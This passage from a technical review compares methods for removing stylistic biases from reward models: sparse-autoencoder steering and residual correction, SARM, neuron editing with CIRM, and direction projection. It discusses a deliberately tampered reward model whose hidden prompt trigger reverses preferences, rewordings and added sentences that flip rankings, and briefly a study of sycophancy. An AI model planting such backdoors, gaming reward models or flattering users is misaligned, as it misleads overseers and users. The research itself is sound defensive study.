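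The team altered the pairs in three ways. In the first, GPT-4o reworded the parts of both responses to which the reward was most sensitive, for up to 15 rounds, stopping as soon as the preference flipped. In the second, the team appended a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one, each a single sentence. The third applied only to a model whose training data other researchers had deliberately tampered with so that a hidden trigger in the prompt reverses its preferences.

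On Anthropic HH, rewording flipped 41.0% of the correct rankings of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and the added sentences flipped 36.0%. This model had the smallest positive gap between RM-Bench's Easy and Hard splits, so a reward model with a small gap there can still be sensitive to wording.

How far the changes preserve meaning is debatable. A sentence that calls a response harmful makes a claim about it, which a reader might reasonably take into account. Some of the rewordings also change the tone. In one published example, a serious remark about using alcohol to calm down becomes "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", and the reward model then prefers the other response. The more casual tone is part of what flips the ranking, which makes the study more relevant to stylistic preference.

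### Detecting the unstable features

For each reward model, the team trained gated SAEs with 16,384 features each. In a gated SAE, one part of the encoder determines whether a feature is active and another sets how strongly. The main experiments use layer 12.

As in SteerRM, the encoder processes every token and the method averages each feature over the response. The team then take the absolute difference between the two responses, feature by feature:

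$$d_j = |\bar z_j(y^w) - \bar z_j(y^l)|$$

Here $y^w$ is the better response and $y^l$ the worse. They call a feature unstable if its average $d_j$ shifts by more than a set threshold when they alter the pairs. They then use a small classifier to distinguish altered pairs from originals based on all the differences at once. For rewordings on the Llama-based Skywork model, the classifier reached 94.6% accuracy with SAE features but only 50.9%, about chance, with raw hidden states.

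The gap is striking because the SAE computes its features from those same hidden states. Part of the reason may be that the SAE applies its threshold to each token before averaging, while the raw-state baselines average first. If one word pushes a coordinate up and another pushes it down by the same amount, the two cancel in the averaged hidden state, but a feature that responds only to the upward push still has a positive average. Testing a dictionary of random directions with the same threshold would separate the benefit of learned features from the benefit of thresholding before averaging.

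The classifier compares reworded text with untouched text, so it could also succeed by recognising GPT-4o's prose. When Claude did the rewording instead, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5%. Raw hidden states gave 53.5%, so the SAE features carried something general, though less than the first figure suggests. A harder test would include rewordings that leave the preference unchanged.

### Suppressing features or correcting the score

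The first repair, feature steering, resembles SteerRM. The team rank features by how much their average activation rises when they alter the responses, take the top 200, and suppress them while the model scores. If $\hat h$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $A$ the set of chosen features, the later layers receive

$$h' = \hat h + \sum_{j \in A} (\eta - 1)\, z_j d_j$$

Setting $\eta = 0$ zeroes the features, and a negative $\eta$ reverses their contribution. The main results use $\eta = -0.001$, which is practically zero.

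The second repair, residual correction, leaves the hidden state alone and adds a learned adjustment to the final score:

$$r' = r + w \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(z) + b$$

LayerNorm rescales the averaged feature activations to a common size, and $w$ holds one learned weight per feature. In altered pairs, training pushes the corrected score of the better response at least one point above that of the other. It also penalizes any adjustment to unaltered responses. The method requires labels showing which response is better, and it leaves the reward model's preference intact while adding a correction meant to offset it.

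The table gives results for Anthropic HH, in per cent. The team kept only pairs that the model ranked correctly in their original form and wrongly once altered, so accuracy before repair is 100 on the originals and 0 on the altered pairs.

| Reward model | Change | Rankings flipped | Altered pairs correct: steering | Altered pairs correct: correction | Originals correct: steering | Originals correct: correction |
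|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | Rewording | 41.0 | 29.5 | 20.5 | 85.8 | 93.8 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | Added sentence | 36.0 | 25.2 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 96.1 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-4B | Rewording | 37.8 | 44.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 | 93.5 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-4B | Added sentence | 33.1 | 60.5 | 95.2 | 74.8 | 93.9 |
| Beaver-7B | Rewording | 53.2 | 25.5 | 65.3 | 92.3 | 85.2 |
| Beaver-7B | Added sentence | 76.0 | 39.3 | 100.0 | 91.4 | 86.8 |
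| Compromised 7B | Rewording | 30.7 | 35.4 | 26.6 | 84.8 | 98.1 |
| Compromised 7B | Added sentence | 26.6 | 50.4 | 92.0 | 82.5 | 95.6 |
| Compromised 7B | Hidden trigger | 92.5 | 95.1 | 21.3 | 95.6 | 97.7 |

Residual correction works well on added sentences, cutting the error on altered pairs from 100% to between 0% and 19%. Rewordings are much harder to correct. In three of the four models, both repairs leave more than half of the flipped rankings wrong.

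On TruthfulQA, correction did better with rewordings, recovering between 52% and 82% of the flipped rankings while keeping at least 96% of the originals correct. These test sets are small, with about 60 pairs for each Skywork model. They are also unusual because they include only the pairs in which the model originally ranked the true answer higher, which was just 28.4% of pairs for both Skywork models.

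The correction also transferred partly to new sentences. It repaired 81.3% of flipped rankings with the original warnings and endorsements, and 68.7% when editorial notes in a different vocabulary replaced them.

### How much of the repair comes from the chosen features

The most informative results come from the controls, which the team ran on the compromised model. They repeated the steering with 200 random features and trained the same kind of correction on raw hidden states. The table shows the percentage of altered Anthropic HH pairs that each version ranked correctly.

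| Method | Rewording | Added sentence | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, chosen features | 35.4 | 50.4 | 95.1 |
| Steering, random features | 34.8 | 27.0 | 14.1 |
| Correction from SAE features | 26.6 | 92.0 | 21.3 |
| Correction from raw hidden states | 18.6 | 74.9 | 14.0 |

The random set contains only about 1% of the dictionary, so few of its features are likely to be active on any given token. Random steering therefore does little more than replace the hidden state with its reconstruction, which is close to the control missing from SteerRM's results. For rewordings, random steering does as well as the real method, probably because of reconstruction error. The search stops as soon as a preference flips, so the two scores are often close, and any disturbance will flip some preferences back.

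For the hidden trigger, the result depends almost entirely on which features are chosen, and suppressing the few that carry the trigger's effect removes it. Added sentences fall in between. This pattern suggests that steering works on signals tied to particular tokens, such as markdown, and works less well on signals spread across a whole response. A confident or casual tone is probably more spread out, apart from stock phrases such as those in SteerRM's politeness test.

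Reconstruction also seems to account for much of the damage. Steering lowered the Qwen-based Skywork model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to between 57.9% and 59.8% with each of the four sets of features that the team had selected, one for each combination of two kinds of change and two datasets. If the suppressed features were responsible, the loss should vary more from set to set. With the set selected for rewordings on Anthropic HH, accuracy on mathematics fell from 73.2% to 37.2%, while accuracy on safety rose slightly, from 92.0% to 93.1%. The team had trained the dictionary only on Anthropic HH, which contains many conversations about safety and probably very little mathematics.

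Residual correction never feeds the autoencoder's reconstruction back into the model. With this correction, both Skywork models stayed within about a point of their original RewardBench 2 scores, and sometimes scored higher.

### A reward model with the dictionary built in

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid the reconstruction problem by never reconstructing anything. Their model, SARM, computes the reward directly from the features:

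$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

They trained an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, using only the hidden state at the last token of each sentence. This token is usually a punctuation mark, and they expected the model to hold a summary of the sentence there. They then discarded all later layers, froze the encoder, and trained the remaining layers and the weights $w_i$ on 80,000 preference pairs. The dictionary thus comes from the base model, as in SteerRM, but here the reward is computed from the dictionary's features during training, so the lower layers can adapt to it.

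When SARM scores a response, it reads the features at the final token only. In the version built on the eight-billion-parameter Llama, at most 192 of 65,536 features are active there, and each adds its own term to the reward. Multiplying one weight by a constant $\alpha$ changes the reward by

$$r' - r = (\alpha - 1)\, w_i z_i$$

Suppose a feature for bulleted lists has a weight of 0.0008 and an activation of 1,000 on some response. It adds 0.8 points to the reward. Because no later layers can distort the edit, setting the weight to zero removes exactly 0.8 points from that response and leaves the score unchanged for any response on which the feature is inactive.

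Zhang and colleagues tried this with the safety feature whose activation differed most between chosen and rejected responses to RewardBench 2's safety prompts. Increasing its influence clearly raised rewards on safety data and barely changed them on unrelated data. They do not show that accuracy changed, and raising the rewards of both responses in a pair equally would not change which one scores higher.

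A single weight in SARM may not control a single concept, because some of the published features look mixed. GPT-4o labelled one feature "ethical considerations", and its weight is +0.000706. The texts that activate it include a warning about sharing sensitive information, but also "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A second feature, for "guidance and support", activates on similar friendly closings, and a third, for "general advice", activates on a book recommendation that ends "Happy reading!" All three have positive weights. Someone who wanted to stop SARM from rewarding courtesy would have to lower several weights, which would also lower the reward for some useful content.

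Building in the dictionary did not make SARM less accurate than other models of its time. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, against 71.8 for an ordinary Skywork model on the same base. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, so the learned features do contribute. Newer models score much higher. The ETH Zürich results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B come to about 83 on the same plain average of six categories.

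The score depends heavily on the layer where the dictionary is placed. In a smaller version with a 28-layer base, it was 36.2 at layer 7, 53.6 at layer 10, 62.5 at layer 14 and 64.2 at layer 21. Early layers evidently hold too little information to judge quality, even though Markdown is already easy to detect there. SteerRM's early edits therefore remove evidence of formatting before the model has used it, while SARM's weight changes alter how much a finished judgement counts.

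*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also builds a reward model on dictionary features, but it uses public SAEs and keeps the language model frozen. It compares the language model's hidden state with 256 decoder directions and trains only a small head on the results. The head has 0.13 million trainable parameters, while the reward models used for comparison have at least 39 million.

### What a dictionary of one's own gains and costs

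Training a dictionary requires only text and the model's hidden states on that text. It doesn't need preference labels, although *BiasReducer* uses supervision for its encoder. The table shows the resources each of the four projects used.

| Work | Source of activations | Position | Features | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riggs and Brinkmann | Reward model | Six layers, 2 to 20 | 32,000 | 125 million tokens, web text and preference data |
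| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | Reward models | Layer 12 | 16,384 | 16 million tokens of preference data |
| *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) | Reward models | Three-quarters of the way up | 16,384 | 100 million tokens of web text, then preference data |
| Zhang and colleagues | Base language model | Halfway up | 65,536 | About 1 billion tokens of web text |

SAFER uses its dictionary to clean training data. Shi and colleagues score each preference pair on 32 safety features, remove the worst-scoring pairs and retrain the reward model. Removing 4% of the pairs raised their larger model's safety accuracy on RewardBench from 94.9% to 96.5%.

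The clearest benefit of training on the reward model itself is access to later layers. The ETH Zürich team also tried layers 4, 20 and 28, and SAE features detected rewordings better than raw hidden states in all of them. Residual correction was stable across the layers, though steering was more sensitive to the choice of layer. Riggs and Brinkmann had less success with later layers, where their dictionaries were harder to interpret and reconstructed the hidden states less well. They suggest that hidden states in a reward model's late layers may not be sums of a few features, in which case fitting the dictionary better would give only limited improvement.

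There is little evidence that a dictionary trained on the reward model fits it better than a borrowed one, because none of these projects compared the two on the same reward model. SAFER comes closest, comparing two dictionaries that were both trained on the reward model, one using only web text and the other also using preference data. With 4% of the pairs removed, the smaller model reached 90.3% safety accuracy using the first dictionary and 94.2% using the second, but with 8% removed, the first did slightly better.

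The large losses from steering the Qwen model suggest that training a dictionary on the reward model itself does not guarantee a good fit. SteerRM, with borrowed dictionaries eight times as large, lost only about one point on RM-Bench's Normal split. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks and layers differ, but a dictionary's size and the breadth of its training text may matter more than which model's activations it was trained on.

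Training requires a modest amount of compute. Zhang and colleagues report 40 hours on a single consumer graphics card (an RTX 3090) for the SAE, and another 40 hours on a data-centre A100 for the reward model. Training the reward model is the larger obstacle for a developer who already has one, because SARM replaces that model instead of editing it. Steering and residual correction keep the existing model but need a new dictionary for each reward model and each layer. SteerRM avoids this training only because it uses a dictionary that someone else trained. Training a dictionary is easier to justify for a developer who expects to remove many preferences from one model, because the same dictionary works for all of them.

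Riggs and Brinkmann propose a change to the training itself that would address the reconstruction problem. An ordinary SAE treats every error in the hidden state alike, whether or not it affects the score. They suggest also penalizing errors in the difference between two rewards. For a pair of responses, one such loss would be

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 + \mu \big[(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2) - (r_1 - r_2)\big]^2$$

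where $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$ are the rewards after reconstruction, and $\mu$ sets how much they matter. Only someone training a dictionary on the reward model can add this term, since a public dictionary for the base model has no reward to preserve.

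## The case for editing neurons

Editing with an SAE means training a dictionary first, and a hidden state loses part of its content when the SAE reconstructs it. Editing neurons avoids both problems, because the reward model already computes their values and an edit can overwrite a few of them while leaving the rest as they were. Shinoda and colleagues at NTT published a method of this kind, Causal Intervention for Reward Models (CIRM), at the ACL conference in July 2026. CIRM requires a few hundred ordinary preference pairs and a way to count each stylistic attribute in them, but no further training of the reward model and no rewritten responses.

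CIRM appears to be the only published paper that edits individual neurons in a reward model, so the case rests largely on it and the two models it edits. These are FsfairX and GRM-gemma2-2B-rewardmodel-ft (GRM), which has two billion parameters.

### Ranking neurons by how closely they follow style

CIRM covers five attributes, all of which a short program can measure:

- length, in characters
- paragraphs, as the number of blank lines between blocks of text
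- word overlap, as the share of the response's tokens that also occur in the prompt
- exclamation marks
- bold text, as the number of double asterisks

Word overlap is the least obvious choice. Shinoda and colleagues include it because models trained on language-understanding tasks often use it as a shortcut.

To find the neurons, they drew 500 random items from RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response. They ran the responses through the reward model and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token, the position the reward head reads. They counted the outputs of many components in each layer as neurons, which gives FsfairX nearly 70,000 per layer.

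They then computed Spearman's correlation between each neuron's activation and each attribute. Spearman's correlation compares ranks instead of raw values. If $d_i$ is the difference between response $i$'s rank by activation and its rank by length, and no two of the $n$ responses tie, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

If a neuron has activations of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9 on responses of 200, 500, 900 and 4,000 characters, the two rankings differ only in the order of the middle two responses, and the rank correlation is $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. The 4,000-character response counts only as the longest of the four, so one extreme case can't dominate the result.

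For each attribute, CIRM selects the $k$ neurons with the highest correlations and the $k$ with the lowest. A neuron whose activation reliably falls as responses get longer has as much information about length as one whose activation rises. The rule comes from Kojima and colleagues (2024), who used it to find language-specific neurons and control which language a model answered in.

Selecting neurons by rank always returns $2k$ neurons, even if none of them correlates strongly with the attribute. If none of GRM's 1.25 million neurons were related to length, the top 5,000 correlations in a sample of this size would all still exceed roughly 0.1. The actual correlations for length are probably much higher, but Shinoda and colleagues don't report them. The ranking for bold text is the least reliable, because few RewardBench responses seem to contain any.

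### Holding the neurons at their medians

When the reward model scores a response, CIRM replaces the activation of each selected neuron with that neuron's median over the validation items. Both responses in a comparison then have the same values at those neurons, whatever their style.

Shinoda and colleagues justify this with causal mediation analysis, a way of dividing an effect into the part that passes through some intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. Write $m(x)$ for the activations of the selected neurons on input $x$, a prompt with its response. An unedited reward model compares two responses by the total effect:

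$$\text{TE} = r(x_1, m(x_1)) - r(x_2, m(x_2))$$

A positive value means that the model prefers the first response. Holding the neurons at fixed values $m^*$ gives the controlled direct effect:

$$\text{CDE} = r(x_1, m^*) - r(x_2, m^*)$$

This is meant to answer a counterfactual question: how would the rewards compare if the two responses had the same style? It does so only if the selected neurons carry all of the style and nothing else. Suppose that they contribute $a_s s + a_c c$ to the reward, where $s$ is style and $c$ is content, and that the rest of the model contributes $b_s s + b_c c$. Then

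$$\text{TE} = (a_s + b_s)\,\Delta s + (a_c + b_c)\,\Delta c \qquad \text{CDE} = b_s\,\Delta s + b_c\,\Delta c$$

The edit removes $a_s$, as intended, but it also removes $a_c$ and leaves $b_s$. In the two-neuron model, comparing responses with neuron 1 held fixed gave a controlled direct effect, which was still a poor measure of content. Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge that their causal graph is simple and may work less well when a bias is spread widely through the model.

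The edit holds a neuron at its median because the choice of constant matters in a transformer, where later steps multiply activations together. In a purely linear model, any constant would do. Holding neuron 1 at 0 instead of 4 lowers every reward in the two-neuron model by 6 and leaves the differences unchanged. But each unit in the feed-forward blocks of these models multiplies the output of an "up" projection by a function of the output of a "gate" projection, and this function is zero when the gate's output is zero. Setting a gate neuron to zero therefore makes the unit's output zero, which discards any information about content in the up neuron, while the median keeps the unit at a typical setting.

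Shinoda and colleagues also tried setting the neurons' activations to zero and copying one response's activations into the other. They report that the median worked best on reward-model benchmarks but give no figures for the alternatives.

### Choosing how many neurons to hold

The remaining decision is $k$, which can differ between attributes. Shinoda and colleagues allowed seven values for each attribute, from 50 to 5,000, which makes 16,807 combinations. They tried 100 of these on the same 500 RewardBench items, using a search method that chose each new combination based on earlier results. They don't say what the search maximised, but it was presumably accuracy.

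| Attribute | $k$ in GRM | $k$ in FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5,000 | 500 |
| Paragraphs | 5,000 | 100 |
| Word overlap | 500 | 100 |
| Exclamation marks | 200 | 50 |
| Bold text | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 10,750 | 950 |
| Neurons held (top and bottom $k$) | 21,500 (1.7%) | 1,900 (0.085%) |

The neuron totals are upper limits because they count any neuron that appears on both lists twice. Some neurons probably do, since longer responses tend to have more paragraphs.

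Several of the selected neuron counts lie at the edge of the permitted range. GRM's count for length and paragraphs is 5,000, the maximum, so holding even more neurons might have worked better. The count for GRM's bold text and for FsfairX's exclamation marks is 50, the minimum. The search did not include zero, so holding no neurons might have been better in either case.

Accuracy on the 500 items is also a coarse measure, because a single item changes it by 0.2 points. That is more than the overall gain CIRM later showed on the rest of RewardBench (0.17 points for GRM and 0.12 for FsfairX). With differences this small, a search over 100 combinations could easily select one that scored best by chance.

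### Results on RewardBench

Shinoda and colleagues tested the edit on the RewardBench items they hadn't used for tuning. For each attribute, they split the pairs into style-aligned pairs, where the preferred response has more of the attribute, and style-opposed pairs, where it has less. A model that rewards the attribute should do better on the style-aligned pairs.

The table shows accuracy (%) before and after the edit. The paper doesn't give the subset sizes, so those below are the smallest that fit the published percentages. The figures in brackets are the net changes in the number of correct pairs, calculated from those sizes.

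| Subset | Pairs | GRM | FsfairX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, aligned | 885 | 89.94 → 90.17 (+2) | 95.14 → 95.25 (+1) |
| Length, opposed | 1,210 | 89.34 → 89.42 (+1) | 77.93 → 78.02 (+1) |
| Paragraphs, aligned | 222 | 92.79 → 93.69 (+2) | 93.24 → 93.69 (+1) |
| Paragraphs, opposed | 279 | 90.68 → 89.61 (−3) | 75.63 → 74.91 (−2) |
| Overlap, aligned | 346 | 92.20 → 91.62 (−2) | 79.48 → 79.48 (0) |
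| Overlap, opposed | 257 | 89.88 → 90.27 (+1) | 82.49 → 83.27 (+2) |
| Exclamation marks, aligned | 141 | 94.33 → 94.33 (0) | 90.78 → 91.49 (+1) |
| Exclamation marks, opposed | 97 | 85.57 → 85.57 (0) | 71.13 → 72.16 (+1) |
| Bold text, aligned | 50 | 94.00 → 94.00 (0) | 94.00 → 94.00 (0) |
| Bold text, opposed | 3 | 100.00 → 100.00 (0) | 66.67 → 66.67 (0) |

Shinoda and colleagues' strongest claim is that CIRM raises accuracy on style-opposed pairs without lowering it elsewhere. Length corrections usually raise accuracy on one length subset and lower it on the other. CIRM improved accuracy on both subsets in both models, and they suggest that editing neurons may be one of the keys to avoiding the trade-off.

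Most of the changes are in the direction Shinoda and colleagues expected, but they are too small to be good evidence. No subset changes by more than three pairs. If an edit changed the outcome of three comparisons and each was equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. The paragraph results went the wrong way in both models, with opposed accuracy falling and aligned accuracy rising. Shinoda and colleagues did not expect this and suggest that edits for different attributes may interfere with each other. They could be right, but a loss of three pairs is also small enough to be noise, as is a gain of one pair.

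The absence of a trade-off is a reason for doubt, because removing a preference should lower the model's accuracy on pairs where that preference helps, as on RM-Bench's Easy split. FsfairX scored 17.21 points higher on length-aligned pairs than on length-opposed ones before the edit and 17.23 points higher afterwards. The two subsets contain different prompts, so part of this gap may reflect difficulty instead of style, but a successful edit should still have narrowed it.

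The simple length penalty did narrow the gap between opposed and aligned pairs. It raised FsfairX's accuracy on the opposed pairs from 77.93% to 85.12% and lowered it on the aligned ones from 95.14% to 93.45%. Because this gained about 87 pairs and lost 15, overall accuracy for this model rose by 3 points. LWR raised it by 3.4 points. Both corrections also helped more than CIRM where the preferred response had fewer exclamation marks (77.32% and 78.35%, against 72.16%), although neither accounts for exclamation marks.

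GRM had little length bias to correct, as its accuracy on the two length subsets differed by only 0.6 points before the edit. The length penalty and CIRM gave it the same overall score, 89.13%. On RM-Bench, CIRM raised GRM's Hard accuracy by about two points and slightly lowered FsfairX's.

The autumn leaves example shows that a very small change in scores can look like a correction. After the edit, FsfairX scores the true answer higher, at −3.0625 against −3.1250 for the false one. Allowing for rounding in the printed digits, all four scores from before and after the edit are multiples of 1/64. This is the gap between neighbouring numbers of this size in bfloat16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models, so the false answer probably led by only one such gap before the edit. Even after the edit, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the true answer only a 51.6% chance of being preferred.

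### Whether the tuning held the edit back

One possible defence of CIRM is that it found the right neurons but the tuning made the edit too weak. Shinoda and colleagues suggest something like this for FsfairX, whose edit involves less than a tenth as many neurons as GRM's. When an edit is tuned for accuracy, there is little reason to remove a preference that matches the benchmark's labels. The preferred response has more bold text in 50 of the 53 pairs in the bold subsets. FsfairX already ranks two of the other three correctly, so removing its preference for bold text could gain at most one pair there.

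This defence doesn't work for length, because the benchmark prefers the shorter response in 1,210 of its 2,095 pairs. FsfairX ranked about 267 of those wrongly. The length penalty shows that a stronger correction would have raised accuracy substantially, so a search for the most accurate setting should have favoured one. The search settled on the top and bottom 500 neurons, which recovered one pair. It may have missed a better setting, since it tried fewer than 1% of the combinations. If it didn't, fixing these neurons either removes little of the length preference or removes content along with it.

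*BiasReducer* uses a different rule to choose the strength of its edits, which would also suit CIRM. For each attribute, it picks the edit that changes the rewards most without lowering accuracy by more than a fixed amount. This rule selects a larger edit over a smaller one when both leave accuracy unchanged, whereas a search for accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between them.

### Where the selected neurons lie

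Shinoda and colleagues counted the top and bottom 500 neurons for each attribute by layer to see where the models represent style. In both models, most of these neurons lie in the early layers, except those for word overlap in FsfairX. The researchers attribute this exception to a summarisation dataset in FsfairX's training, since summaries naturally repeat words from the prompt. SteerRM's Markdown features also came mostly from early layers (1 to 3).

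The neurons for length are mostly in the query projections, while those for the other attributes are often in the up and gate projections. Query projections compute the queries used in attention, where each token's query determines which earlier tokens it takes information from. Shinoda and colleagues argue that length neurons are there because only the last token's queries can attend to the whole text. This can't be the full explanation, because a layer computes its queries before its attention gathers any information. A query neuron can therefore track length only if earlier layers have already brought that information to the last token.

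They interpret the early position as a sign that the model picks up style through shallow processing, and as a reason why an edit there can leave general performance intact. But an early component need not be purely stylistic, as Nadaf (2026) shows in *reward-lens*. Nadaf swapped one component's activations between the preferred and the dispreferred response in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and measured how far the reward moved. On a pair that differed in helpfulness, the feed-forward blocks of the first two layers had the largest effects (30.3 and 11.5 points). On a pair that differed in correctness, attention in layers 9 to 14 had the largest effects. Nadaf used only one pair for each quality, so the exact order of the components means little.

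Work on language-model judges, which write out a rating instead of computing it with a reward head, suggests the same. *Beyond Scores* (2026) traced deliberately corrupted text through two such judges, Themis and Prometheus. The feed-forward blocks of layers 0 to 5 registered every type of corruption at the altered word.

The position of the neurons may also help explain why the edit has so little effect. CIRM considers only activations at the last token. If the replacement applies only there, earlier tokens still carry information about headings, bold text and length, and attention in later layers can bring it back to the last token after the edit. SteerRM avoids this by editing every token. Nadaf's swaps also covered the whole sequence, so their large effects don't show that an early edit at the last token alone would have much effect.

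### What a correlation can't establish

A neuron that correlates strongly with style may also carry a good deal of other information. In the two-neuron model, the activations are $s + c$ and $s - c$. If style and content vary independently and by the same amount, each neuron has a correlation of about 0.7 with style, but half of its variance comes from content. The two neurons therefore rank equally, even though holding the first fixed reverses the preference for style and holding the second fixed strengthens it.

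In real preference data, style and content don't vary independently. A neuron that measured only how informative a response is would therefore correlate with length. CIRM could then select that neuron and hold it at a fixed value, and the reward model would lose a useful signal.

Another problem comes from pooling responses to different prompts. A request for a program usually gets a longer answer than a question about a date, so a neuron that activates on requests for programs will seem to track length. But a reward model only compares responses to the same prompt, and this neuron would have much the same activation for both responses, so holding it constant would hardly change the comparison. If many of the selected neurons are like this, CIRM could hold thousands of them constant and change almost nothing, which is close to what the RewardBench results show.

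Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, found this kind of error in a related method, which ranks attention heads (the parallel units within a layer's attention) by how strongly they seem to contribute to social bias in chat models. Across four ways of phrasing the prompts, the heads' score correlated at −0.76 with response length, so the heads seemed to track length. But length explained only 1% of the variation in the score among responses to the prompts that asked for one short sentence. The phrasing of the prompt alone explained 64% of the variation in the full set.

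CIRM could avoid the problem with the data it already uses, since every RewardBench item has two responses to one prompt. For each neuron, the ranking would correlate the difference in activation with the difference in length:

$$\rho_{\text{pair}} = \text{Spearman}\big(m_j(x_1) - m_j(x_2),\; \text{len}(x_1) - \text{len}(x_2)\big)$$

A neuron that depends only on the prompt has a difference of zero in every pair, so it would be excluded, but neurons for informativeness would remain. Excluding those requires pairs with the same content in two styles, like SteerRM's.

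The results also lack a comparison with random neurons. Holding 21,500 arbitrary neurons at their medians would disturb the scores too, and might easily change two or three pairs in a subset. Alam's study uses a suitable control. It compares the selected heads with ten random sets, each made by replacing every selected head with a random one from the same layer. The random sets differed widely in their effects, so a single one would have been a poor control. Compared with the random sets, none of the sets that the method selected reduced the rate of biased answers.

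### Selecting neurons with a probe

Two other recent papers edit neurons in language models that are not reward models. Both select the neurons with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from many activations. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) zeroes the 20% of neurons with the largest weights in a probe for value, in a Qwen model trained for mathematics. This disrupted a second group of neurons in later layers far more than zeroing a random 20% did. CIRM lacks this random control. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) trains a probe on SAE features to predict sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. It then converts the probe's weights into scores for individual neurons and fine-tunes only the highest-scoring ones. This requires training, but it lets the neurons' activations keep varying with content instead of fixing each at a constant.

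A probe can also find a style signal that a ranking of single neurons misses. In the two-neuron model, neither neuron measures style accurately, but half their sum, $\tfrac{1}{2}(s + c) + \tfrac{1}{2}(s - c)$, equals $s$ exactly. The probe therefore puts a weight of one half on each neuron, and these weights define a direction in the hidden state. An edit can remove that direction without holding either neuron fixed.

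## The case for removing a direction without a sparse dictionary

Three methods reduce reward-model biases without a sparse dictionary, using directions that come from averages or covariances. A developer can find a style direction with little compute by averaging the hidden states of responses that have the style, averaging those of responses that lack it, and subtracting one average from the other. Sun and colleagues tried this with Markdown, saw accuracy collapse, and concluded that effective debiasing requires a sparse dictionary. The three other methods do far less damage, and they differ from the failed attempt mainly in how they use the direction.

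### Why a constant shift can't change a ranking

Researchers developed activation steering for chat models. For example, adding the same vector to a model's hidden states can make it more polite by making some words more likely. The vector doesn't need to depend on the text, since the aim is to shift everything the model writes in one direction.

A reward model's output is only useful in comparison with another score, so a shift that affects both responses equally achieves nothing. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the vectors that the reward head reads for two responses, and let the score be $r = w \cdot h + b$. Subtracting a vector $d$ from both gives

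$$r_1' - r_2' = w \cdot (h_1 - d) - w \cdot (h_2 - d) = w \cdot (h_1 - h_2) = r_1 - r_2$$

The vector $d$ changes both scores by the same amount, $w \cdot d$, so the result of every comparison stays the same, no matter how large $d$ is or how well it represents style.

Projection subtracts a different amount from each response, depending on how much of the direction the response contains. If $\hat d$ is $d$ scaled to length 1, then

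$$r_1' - r_2' = w \cdot (h_1 - h_2) - \big(\hat d \cdot (h_1 - h_2)\big)(w \cdot \hat d)$$

The last term is the part of the score difference that comes from the two responses differing along $\hat d$, and projection removes exactly that part.

In the two-neuron model, the correct plain response has activations (3, −1) and a reward of 5, and the incorrect rich response has activations (6, 4) and a reward of 7. Their styles differ by 4, so the average difference between rich and plain text is (4, 4). Subtracting this vector from both responses leaves activations of (−1, −5) and (2, 0), with rewards of 1 and 3. The incorrect response still scores 2 higher, whereas projecting out the same direction corrected the ranking.

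The cancellation is exact only at the reward head. Subtracting a constant in an earlier layer also leaves the difference between two hidden states unchanged at that layer. It can still change rankings, but only because the later layers are nonlinear and may process the shifted states differently.

### What SteerRM's comparison tested

Sun and colleagues subtracted inside the network. For each target layer $\ell$, they averaged the difference between the hidden states of the Markdown and plain versions in their 500 matched pairs, and subtracted the result from the hidden states of every response:

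$$d_\ell = \text{mean}\big(h_\ell^{\text{Markdown}} - h_\ell^{\text{plain}}\big) \qquad h_\ell' = h_\ell - d_\ell$$

The table shows the six models' RM-Bench accuracy (%) after subtraction. The last column gives the gap between the Easy and Hard splits before and after.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 | 52.1 | 41.6 → −60.7 |
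| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 20.3 | 54.2 | 80.9 | 51.8 | 30.2 → −60.6 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | 46.8 | 46.4 | 49.6 | 47.6 | 40.3 → −2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | 43.1 | 48.7 | 55.7 | 49.2 | 34.5 → −12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 53.9 | 48.6 | 44.4 | 49.0 | 58.0 → 9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 65.1 | 60.9 | 52.6 | 59.5 | 46.9 → 12.5 |

The Skywork model's preference for rich style reversed. Its Easy accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8%, while its Hard accuracy rose from 47.3% to 81.5%. A reversal alone would have swapped the original Easy and Hard figures and left Normal accuracy at about 75%. Normal accuracy fell to 54.0% and safety accuracy from 96.5% to 50.1%, so the edited model had also lost most of its ability to judge content. URM, its fine-tuned relative, changed in almost the same way. QRM, Tulu and the base model scored between 43% and 56% on every split, close to guessing.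 Tulu's Hard accuracy rose by 10.5 points, but random guessing would have raised it more.

These results are good evidence against subtracting the full average difference in a reward model's early layers. Subtracting the same vector from both responses' states leaves $h_1 - h_2$ unchanged at the edited layer, so it removes no information about how the responses differ in content or style. The collapse must happen later, when the remaining layers process states unlike any in their training. Sun and colleagues instead attribute it to entanglement, arguing that the average difference overlaps with directions that represent content, so subtracting it also removes information about content.

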